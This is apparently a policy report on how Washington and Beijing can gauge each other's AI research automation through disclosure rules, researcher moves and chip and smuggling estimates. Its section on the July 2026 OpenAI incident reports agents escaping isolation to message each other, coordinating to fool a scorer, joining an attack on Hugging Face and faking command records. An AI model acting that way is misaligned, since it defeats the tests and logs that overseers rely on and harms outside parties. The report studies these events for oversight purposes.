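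The largest developers would also have to open their records and systems to a licensed outside organisation, which would assess at least every six months how they handle risk, including risk from internal use. But companies would have to publish a report on a model only when they made it available to customers or other third parties, so a model used only internally would not need one.

The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. As training methods become more efficient, a company could increasingly do its research with models below the threshold.

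The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, is the only one of these measures that deals directly with research automation. The text quoted by IFP would require reports on internal models able to "materially accelerate or automate" AI research and development, but only if the ability appears "when unprompted". A company could argue that this excludes a model that automates research because staff told it to.

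Neither bill looks close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, the day it was introduced. By late September, Congress was at an impasse and President Trump still opposed federal legislation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Washington therefore relies on voluntary arrangements. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to give CAISI early versions of their models. In August the White House added an unpublished framework under which companies can submit closed models for up to 30 days of government review before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials want models as close to launch-ready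 as possible.

By that stage the company's own researchers may have used the model for months, and the review doesn't cover the work the model has already done. During the review, staff would reportedly have only limited access to the model. A company that keeps a model purely for research would have no launch to prepare for and so no reason to submit it.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised outside audits and internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. An independent committee of each company's board would review progress reports on the controls. Duball does not mention these reports going to the government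 or the public, and writes that the White House announced no means of enforcement.

### Chinese registration, safety tests and listing documents

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. It publishes the names of the services and their providers but does not publish their files.

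An American analyst who obtained those files would probably learn little from them about research automation. The accompanying standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, most of which concern what the model might output, such as politically forbidden or discriminatory content. The Interim Measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so the system doesn't cover internal deployment, the activity that matters most for research automation.

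State-backed institutes test for a wider set of dangers. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published an assessment of Chinese and American models that covered seven areas of risk, including "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D". The assessment shows that Chinese government-funded researchers take the subject seriously. But they tested models that were already available, so their results do not show what Chinese companies do with models they have not released.

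The Hong Kong listing documents of Zhipu and MiniMax are more useful, although they were written for investors. Zhipu reported spending about 1.6 billion yuan on research in the first half of 2025, roughly 70% of it on computing services. MiniMax, which had fewer than 400 employees, reported spending about $180 million on research in the first nine months of 2025. Auditors check the accounts, and directors can be liable for false statements, so these figures deserve more trust than a claim in a product launch.

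Company accounts usually separate research spending from the cost of serving customers, so outsiders can get some idea of how much a company spends on research computing. If that spending rises much faster than the number of researchers, each researcher is directing more computation. Automation would have that effect, but so would larger training runs, and the accounts do not show whether a person or a model designed an experiment.

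The figures also arrive late. Companies listed in Hong Kong publish half-year results up to two months after the period ends, so January's spending may not appear until the end of August. At the 3.6-month doubling time METR reported in November 2026, time horizons grow more than fourfold in those eight months. At the slower rate IFP cites, with a doubling time of roughly seven months, they still more than double.

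| Source of information | Public, so the rival can read it | For the company's own government only |
|---|---|---|
| US system cards and research figures | Test results, and whatever else the company chooses to publish | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | Framework covering internal use | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Framework covering internal use | Serious incidents |
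| US pre-release review (voluntary) | Nothing, not even the rules | Closed models shortly before launch |
| Joint Commitment (voluntary) | The promises themselves | Nothing promised; progress reports go to company boards |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Framework; redacted audit reports | Summaries of risk from internal use; incidents within 72 hours |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Nothing | Reports on internal models that speed up AI research |
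| Chinese registration | Names of registered services | Security assessments, with internal use exempt |
| Chinese state-backed safety tests | Published results for available models | Any unpublished results |
| Hong Kong listing documents | Research spending, staff numbers and business risks | Nothing |

### What the OpenAI incident revealed

The fullest public account of AI at work inside an American laboratory is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26. It followed an accident in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then let three outside researchers work on its premises for six days, and the report presents their findings.

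The incident began when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skill. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they were looking for ways to fool the scoring software.

Most of the roughly 1,300 agent records that METR examined were very long, often many millions of tokens. If 20,000 agents had used an average of a million tokens each, both deliberately low guesses, the test would have used 20 billion tokens. To convert that into computing power, an analyst would need to know the size of the models, which OpenAI does not publish.

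About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased model, which OpenAI described as a research model not intended for production. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* says it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model on public sale. A foreign analyst who estimates the internal gap from how long American companies hold their models before release would miss a model like this, because it was not meant for release. METR did not investigate whether it contributed to later products in other ways, such as by generating training data.

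The agents also organised something close to a research programme to cheat. One, which called itself PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted part of the name), sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active, and other agents passed on pieces of that work. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would inform the group. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that agents working alone probably could not have. The group never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied, and METR warned that the AI agents it used to read the records may have exaggerated how impressive the coordination was.

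The incident revealed most about how closely people supervise the agents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Duball relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about security months before the breach. A reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude that OpenAI was running very large numbers of agents with less supervision than its own staff thought wise.

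The investigation is much weaker evidence of how far OpenAI has automated its research. Testing models is part of AI research, but a company whose scientists still made every important decision could also launch tens of thousands of agents to run a test. If the milestone is "AI systems lead most research projects", the likelihood ratio of this evidence is probably only a little above 1. Details of how the research model was trained and used might have helped more, but OpenAI redacted them.

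OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's account except a description of the investigation's scope and terms. It also limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR stated that OpenAI had made no other redactions important to METR's conclusions, except those noted in the text.

A fuller inquiry would have to explain where the behaviour came from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR would want to establish, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the misbehaviour. The findings would help other companies avoid the same mistake, but they would also reveal a good deal to a rival about how OpenAI trains its agents.

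### Whether American openness helps China

Companies often argue that disclosure would help their competitors, and a similar argument between countries is that American openness gives China an advantage. IFP rejects most of this argument because it thinks nearly all the leading companies in both countries already understand the general technical measures of AI progress, so publishing them is unlikely to change the balance between the two countries. It also notes that American companies used to publish far more. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training and data in detail in 2020, and Google published detailed results in 2022 on how computing power and data affect a model's abilities.

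The companies' behaviour suggests that some of what they know is still secret. Anthropic, for instance, cut material from METR's assessment of its research because the material could have helped other developers. Anthropic may have had OpenAI in mind as much as any Chinese company, but Chinese companies would have read the material too. IFP accepts part of this objection. It would withhold recent breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about, and it opposes any legal duty to publish research measures.

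IFP's argument works better for some kinds of information than for others. OpenAI's success rates for its coding agents show how far the company has got but give a competitor almost no help in reaching the same point. The same is true of figures on how often people review an agent's work. But IFP also wants companies to publish how performance improves as they expand reinforcement learning, which it says outsiders understand poorly. A laboratory that lacked those results could skip many expensive experiments by reading them.

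Figures on progress can still affect what a rival does. Beijing might spend more on AI if it saw evidence of a large American lead, while evidence of a modest one might prevent a false alarm. Withholding the figures might not reassure Beijing either, given suspicions like Tang's of a hidden American lead.

Confidential reporting suits training methods and other details that a competitor could copy. The FRONTIER Act would let companies redact their public reports to protect trade secrets or national security, provided they sent the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. That would give the U.S. government better information without giving it to Chinese laboratories, but it would also gather several companies' secrets in one place. The bill would limit access to officials who need the information, but any state attorney general could opt in to receive the incident and risk reports.

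Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the oversight works. Nolan quotes the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation on the unpublished White House framework: "If only tech companies know what’s in the rulebook, it doesn’t work." Beijing would have the same difficulty, because it would have to rely on Washington's account of what the companies had reported.

It makes sense for companies to publish how much research AI systems do and how closely people supervise them, and to report training methods to regulators in confidence. Beijing would still gain more from public disclosure than Washington, because China's registration rules wouldn't produce a document like METR's account of the July incident. Beijing's advantage here partly offsets what Washington learns from Chinese open weights.

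### What each government knows about its own laboratories

An agreement might require each government to declare whether AI systems lead most research projects at any of its companies. The US government could not make that declaration today using only the information it is legally entitled to. California receives summaries of catastrophic risk, and federal officials see some models shortly before launch, but neither arrangement covers whether people or AI systems lead the research. An order that President Biden signed in 2023 required developers to report large training runs to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

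Officials could ask the companies, and most would probably answer, but the government is short of the expertise needed to check the answers. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside the companies, where they could see major research projects and internal deployments. The FRONTIER Act might not solve the problem even if it passed. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong post, argues that the bill does little to establish the office that would carry it out.

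A company may also be wrong about itself. OpenAI's understanding of the July incident was still changing while METR's team was on site. At least 96 of the agent records contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but could not rule out subtler ones. As a company hands more work to agents, it relies more on such records to know what they did, and a government's declaration would rely on them too.

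Beijing can probably get answers from developers more easily than Washington can. The Commerce Ministry summoned leading developers in July without waiting for a new law. If the proposed export rules take effect, licence applications could also give the ministry details of the most advanced models before developers publish the models.

The power to demand information is useful only if officials know what to ask for. China's registration system was designed to control what chatbots tell the public, and it doesn't measure research automation. If Beijing asked each company what share of its research is done by AI, one might count lines of code, another might count hours of staff time, and a third might repeat the figure it gave its shareholders.

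## Learning from where researchers train, work and move

Someone who has worked in an AI laboratory can explain things about it that outsiders can't learn from its papers, models and official filings. For example, an engineer who recently left OpenAI would know whether colleagues still read the code their agents write or only check that it runs.

### What a researcher takes to a new job

Suppose a team tried ten ways of training agents to do long tasks and only one worked. If the company publishes anything, it will describe the method that worked. A team member who joins a competitor also remembers the nine that failed, which can save the new employer months of computing time. That person knows which tasks the old team handed to AI, how often the agents got stuck, and whether managers let the agents choose experiments. A competitor may care more about the training method, but a government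 trying to measure research automation would care most about how the team used AI.

Researchers can lawfully change employers and use the skills and general knowledge they learned in an earlier job, but they cannot take source code, model weights or internal documents with them. Unpublished results that a researcher carries only in memory are harder to classify, because a confidentiality agreement can cover them. Criminal cases against insiders have typically concerned copied files rather than the job change itself.

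Researchers also learn from each other through ordinary professional contact. In October 2026, a Beijing-based AI safety group met OpenAI employees in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Chinese AI Safety Delegation Briefs OpenAI Staff in San Francisco* (2026). They discussed China's approach to safety and whether countries could coordinate a slowdown. Each group probably learned something about how the other thinks without either revealing secrets.

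### How many stay and how many return

The best data on Chinese researchers in the United States come from a small sample. In 2020 the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, picked 175 papers at random from the 1,428 accepted at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, and looked up their 675 authors. Of these, 100 had a first degree from a Chinese university and worked or studied at an American institution. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced the same 100 people through LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones, and three had gone elsewhere.

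With only 100 people, the true share who moved to China could plausibly be between 5% and 18%. The result fits older evidence from CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*, which reports that, through 2018, nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years. But of the 87 people in the sample of 100 who stayed, 40 were professors and only 41 worked for companies, so the sample may include few people from laboratories like OpenAI and Anthropic. People in the sample are also classified by where they took their first degree, and some may now be American citizens.

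The few who went back have been influential. One, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. Another founded a start-up, two took senior jobs at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study from the Hoover Institution think tank at Stanford University, Johnston and Zegart traced the careers of the 223 people behind the first five major papers from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their June 2026 update covers seven papers and 356 people. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and most are now in China. Of the contributors who had moved between countries,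 70.3% ended up in China.

That 70% doesn't contradict the 10% in the Carnegie sample. Johnston and Zegart counted people who had worked on DeepSeek's papers, so their data would leave out a Chinese researcher who studied in California and then spent a career at Google. Their figure therefore can't show how likely a Chinese researcher in the United States is to go home. It is better evidence of how little a leading Chinese laboratory depends on people with American experience. Even among the contributors with American ties, 63% in the 2025 study had spent just one year in the country.

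Neither study counts Americans who work in Chinese laboratories, and there are probably very few. The U.S. government is more likely to learn from Chinese researchers who have worked at a company like DeepSeek and later moved abroad.

Fewer Chinese researchers may come to the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang note that researchers of Chinese origin made up 29% of sampled NeurIPS authors in 2019 and nearly half in 2022. Over the same period, the share of authors working at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%. If more of China's best researchers never leave, fewer will bring home first-hand knowledge of American laboratories.

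### From OpenAI to Tencent

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, is the most prominent recent example of a researcher who moved from an American AI lab to a Chinese one. According to Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (姚顺雨)* (2026), he worked at OpenAI from June 2024 to September 2025, on Deep Research and on Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. 零态LT's *执掌腾讯AI的姚顺雨，坐到了马化腾旁边* (2026) reports that Tencent met him at a conference in 2024 and kept in touch for more than a year. The company announced his appointment on December 17, 2025. As chief scientist he reports to Tencent's president, and he also runs the company's departments for AI infrastructure and large language models, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026).

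*姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯* (郑, 2026) reports that Yao threw out a lot of training data that did little for the model, had the model and Tencent's Yuanbao app designed together, and moved the team away from chasing places on public leaderboards. Tencent released a preview of its Hy3 model in April 2026 and the full version by early July. The company said the full version made half as many common-sense errors as the preview in tests based on real use.

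Tencent's leaders can presumably now ask Yao how OpenAI built agents, and how much its researchers relied on them, before he left in September 2025. That probably helps Tencent judge which ideas are worth trying. But OpenAI didn't announce its "research intern" until a year after he left, so he can't know first-hand how the company works with it.

The improvement in Tencent's models is not evidence that Yao disclosed anything confidential. Cleaning up training data is common practice, and before joining OpenAI he had already published his best-known method, ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Tencent also increased the computing power it used in the later stages of training Hy3, which could account for much of the gain. More generally, a Brookings Institution researcher told a House committee that Chinese laboratories were making genuine innovations of their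 own (Chan, 2026).

It's also hard to infer what the Chinese government has learned from Yao. On October 8, he sat beside Tencent's founder, Ma Huateng, during a high-level official visit to the company's headquarters. Officials evidently have access to him, but the seating doesn't show what they asked or what he told them. Tencent also has reason to keep useful knowledge to itself, because it competes with other Chinese laboratories.

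Several recruits could tell Tencent more than one could. Yonglong Tian, who had also worked at OpenAI, joined in the summer and by September was leading Tencent's work on models that handle images and video as well as text, according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026). Tencent can compare his account with Yao's, and his knowledge is more recent if he left OpenAI later. Phoenix Technology's *姚顺雨重整腾讯多模态路线* (2026) relays reports that a researcher from Elon Musk's xAI also joined, but warns against using these moves to draw quick conclusions about the team.

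American analysts can learn from Yao's team too. *Tencent's Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*, from Yicai Global, reports that the team, including Yao, answered questions on Reddit for two hours on November 21. They said that they were investing heavily in large-scale reinforcement learning, that their next model would be much bigger, and that their new Hy4 model often thinks for too long. These answers give analysts some idea of what the team is using its computing power for, but they don't show how much of its research is automated.

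### Whether Beijing gets the better view

A study cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* found that 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. No comparable group of Americans works in Chinese laboratories. This imbalance suggests, but does not prove, that Beijing can see more of American progress than Washington can see of Chinese progress.

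But most of those researchers stay in the United States and do not report to any government. They also see only part of what their employer does. Someone who works on image generation may not know how much computing power another team gives its research agents, and companies can restrict access to their most sensitive projects.

If an American laboratory employed 300 researchers who graduated from Chinese universities, and they left at the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found, 10% over six years, about five would move to China each year. If one in five of those knew how the whole company divides research between people and AI, only about one person with that knowledge would move each year.

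One person can still be valuable, because a single researcher can say roughly whether people still choose the experiments. The United States probably gets fewer such people from Chinese laboratories than China gets from American ones. China therefore likely has some advantage, but it depends on a handful of well-placed returnees, or their new employers, telling the Chinese government what they know.

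Suspecting everyone with a Chinese background would do a lot of harm and yield little information. Sheehan and Zhuang describe high-profile indictments of Chinese researchers in the United States, many of which collapsed on further investigation. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Suspicion could also lead to more knowledge reaching China, since a researcher whose colleagues distrust them has another reason to accept an offer from Tencent.

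American companies do have to protect themselves. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they are recruiting from American intelligence agencies. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that vetting staff according to risk would let laboratories protect national security and keep recruiting the best researchers from around the world. Limiting access by role has a similar advantage and also guards against leaks by American employees.

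### Limits on travel, visas and hiring

China's reported travel controls on private AI companies began at DeepSeek early in 2026. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that employers have asked top researchers to hand over their passports. By May, the controls covered people at Alibaba and other companies, who needed official approval before travelling abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). In September, the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk relayed a Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. The family requirement was not a blanket travel ban, and it was unclear how many families it covered. These accounts rely on unnamed sources.

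A formal regulation took effect on September 15 (translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). It lets the Commerce Ministry and other central departments stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if the person has broken technology export rules and may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Officials normally have to give written reasons, but they need not notify the person at all if doing so could affect national security.

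The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) reads the regulation as requiring an actual violation. Under that reading, officials could not use it against someone merely for working at DeepSeek. But the reported approval system depends on a person's job, so it probably rests on some other authority or on pressure from employers. Timewell (2026), a Japanese company, had found no implementing rules or reported uses of the new power by November 6. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), warned that officials could define the grounds for a ban vaguely and adjust them easily.

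If fewer Chinese researchers attend conferences abroad or take foreign jobs, Washington loses lawful conversations about how their laboratories work. Beijing also loses what those researchers would have heard from Americans. The controls could discourage people like Yao from going home if they fear they won't be able to leave again. But learning who needs permission gives Washington a hint about whose work Chinese officials consider important.

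American limits mostly affect people trying to enter the country or stay in it. From 2018, because of actual and proposed restrictions on student visas, many Chinese researchers faced long delays and didn't know whether they could finish their degrees. In 2025 the Trump administration targeted international students over alleged visa violations. The security company Recorded Future warned that this could undermine America's lead in AI (*Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, 2025). The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes a broader crackdown on immigration and growing anti-China sentiment in Silicon Valley.

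Export controls can also restrict hiring. American law generally treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, unless that person is a permanent resident or has certain other protected status. If Washington placed a model under export controls, a company might need a licence before some of its own staff could work on it.

In the short run, visa trouble may push researchers back to China with recent knowledge of American laboratories. Over several years, it should reduce the number who return, and so how much Beijing can learn from them. American laboratories would also employ fewer people who read Chinese research easily and have friends in the field in China, so Washington might learn less about Chinese progress too.

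### What hiring can show about automation

A laboratory that hands coding and routine experiments to AI may recruit fewer junior researchers, since new graduates usually start with that work. A laboratory that is short of money, or doesn't have enough chips to keep new staff busy, would also recruit fewer. Chip shortages are a particular problem in China, where Chan notes that companies have limited access to both chips and capital.

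Comparing hiring with spending on research computing helps to separate these explanations.

| Junior hiring | Spending on research computing | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Automation, or a decision to put money into larger training runs |
| Falls | Falls | Shortage of money or chips |
| Rises | Rises | General expansion, with or without automation |
| Rises | Falls | A change of strategy, or cheaper computing |

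Suppose junior hiring falls at 50% of the laboratories that have passed a given level of automation and at 30% of those that haven't. The likelihood ratio for a fall in hiring is then only about 1.7. If the fall in hiring coincides with a rise in spending on research computing at 40% of the automated laboratories and 10% of the others, the ratio for the two signs together is 4. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

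Growth in staff doesn't rule out automation either. DeepSeek's pool of authors grew from 223 to 356 in a year, but the larger figure is a cumulative count over more papers and may include people who have left. A company may also hire more researchers because AI makes each of them more productive. The wording of job advertisements could be more revealing than the number of jobs, for instance if a company stopped seeking people to write training code and started seeking people to check the work of agents.

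## Counting chips, data centers and electricity

A company can hide how its staff work more easily than it can hide the computers they use. AI chips come from a few factories, the best cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and large numbers of them need big buildings and a lot of electricity. An analyst can start with the chips a rival has made or imported, then estimate how many it has installed and how much computing power they deliver. The last steps are to estimate what share of that power goes to research and how many AI research agents that share could run.

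Analysts usually convert chips into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the rated computing speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.77. The unit can be misleading because it leaves out memory and software. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules, counts as only 0.15 but is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models.

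### Where China gets its computing power

The fullest public estimate is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter about China and technology. It adds up four sources.

| Source | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 1.4 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 2 |
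| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 3 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | 7 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 2.7 |

A second ChinaTalk analyst independently estimated how much computing power China's models need for training and use, and reached almost the same total. ChinaTalk is still confident only that the figure is accurate to within a factor of ten.

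A Chinese government speech put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit operations, or about 800,000 if they counted 8-bit operations. The higher number is close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

China's share of the world's AI computing power also depends on what an analyst includes. Excluding smuggled chips, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises customs records suggesting that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China. ChinaTalk's total, which includes chips rented abroad, is about 14%.

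### How analysts estimate smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first method counts chips that leave the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of them. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the missing 50,000 or so went to China.

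Epoch AI then guesses that investigators and reporters detect between 10% and 80% of smuggling, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This adjustment alone could raise the 282,000 to anywhere from 350,000 to 2.8 million. After also allowing for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, Epoch AI gets a median estimate of 530,000 from this method.

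The second method estimates sales within China, where reselling restricted chips is legal and sellers advertise. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by what each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000 chips), then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid the open market. The median estimate is 700,000.

ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate is lower than Epoch AI's but well within its range. CNAS (2025) had estimated that smuggled chips made up 1% to 40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024. These estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its count of sellers. One piece of news can also change an estimate a lot. When the Supermicro case became public, ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

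Trade records offer a separate check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, but so could differences in how customs offices record goods in transit. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records for diverted chips and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the total.

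On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Huang had good commercial reasons not to acknowledge smuggling, so his testimony is strong evidence that it happens. It does little to narrow the estimates, which already assume large-scale smuggling.

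### Chinese production and rented chips

Huawei accounts for about three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power in ChinaTalk's count. In its study of whether Huawei can catch up with Nvidia, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4% of the computing power it expects Nvidia to ship that year. CFR put the share at 4%, even after assuming that Huawei would make two million chips.

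Epoch AI bases its estimate on memory supply, because Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. It estimates that about half of the 2026 chips use a slower but more plentiful type of memory. Another 510,000 depend on stockpiled Samsung memory or smuggled HBM, so smuggling makes even the count of Chinese chips less certain. The news site Forkast warned that Huawei may struggle to make one million chips without more foreign memory.

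Counting only processor factories would give a much higher number. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could make tens of millions of processor dies a year for Huawei if it devoted all its advanced production lines to them. Those dies would be of little use for AI without memory.

Huawei's revenue provides another rough check on its chip output. The company expects to earn about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. That is $8,000 for each of the 1.5 million chips Epoch AI expects it to deliver, well below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's best model. Either the other models are cheap or Huawei will deliver fewer chips than Epoch AI expects.

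Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which American export controls generally allow. ChinaTalk estimated this rented capacity from known projects, such as a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, plus an allowance for unknown ones. It considers this its least certain estimate, although it gives a wider range for smuggling. It asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their computing power serves Chinese customers, and none would answer.

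ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between countries. One of its readers replied that Chinese restrictions on exporting data are probably a bigger obstacle. Distance would probably matter less for research agents, which mostly exchange text and can tolerate a short delay. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the chairman, Tim Scott, citing reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

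### How export controls make the count harder

Export controls are meant to limit China's computing power, but they also make it harder to measure. A licensed sale leaves a record of the buyer and the number of chips, and Nvidia reports the revenue to its shareholders, while smugglers try to leave no record. This is why ChinaTalk's high estimate is 1.4 times its low estimate for licensed chips, but seven times its low estimate for smuggled ones.

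Chinese companies had bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20 chips by April 2025, when Washington restricted sales. According to the Financial Times, smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July. Some demand that would have appeared in Nvidia's accounts probably moved to the grey market.

Beijing's decisions can have the same effect. Forkast reports that in May 2026 Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten large Chinese companies, but the deals stalled because Chinese regulators had not cleared them. If those companies bought Huawei chips instead, Washington would have to estimate how many they had bought, rather than reading the number from a licence.

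But a better count isn't a good reason to sell China more chips, since every H200 sold would also add to China's computing power. Washington could instead learn about rented chips by requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. The Biden administration proposed such a rule in January 2024, and ChinaTalk wants Congress or the Commerce Department to put one into effect. IFP also recommends that the Commerce Department track where American chips are sold.

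### What Beijing can count in the United States

An analyst in Beijing can start with company accounts. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All five publish quarterly results, as does Nvidia. The sales database in Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses financial reports and company disclosures to estimate how many chips each supplier has sold.

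These counts also contain errors. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. The correction removed about a million H100-equivalents, roughly 5% of the world total. This error is much smaller than the uncertainty about China, where the top of ChinaTalk's range is 2.7 times the bottom. The visibility gap, the difference in how well each state can observe the same activity in the other, therefore favours Beijing in counting chips.

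AI companies rent much of their computing power, so knowing who owns the chips isn't enough to tell who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Epoch AI thinks the share was probably under half even with Google's and Meta's AI laboratories included.

Spending figures help to estimate a single company's computing power. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, $10 billion would rent about 2.3 million of them for the quarter, and at $1 an hour, twice as many. Both figures are in the same range as ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China, although that estimate is for an earlier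 date.

Local records can show where the next chips will go. A county building permit gives the size of a data center and roughly when construction will start. Backup generators and gas turbines usually need an air-quality permit, which lists their number and power. A utility may have to ask state regulators to approve a new substation or a special contract, and its application can state how many megawatts the customer wants. Developers sometimes apply through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names, and utilities may black out the customer's identity. Once construction starts, analysts can follow it in commercial satellite images and see when the cooling equipment arrives.

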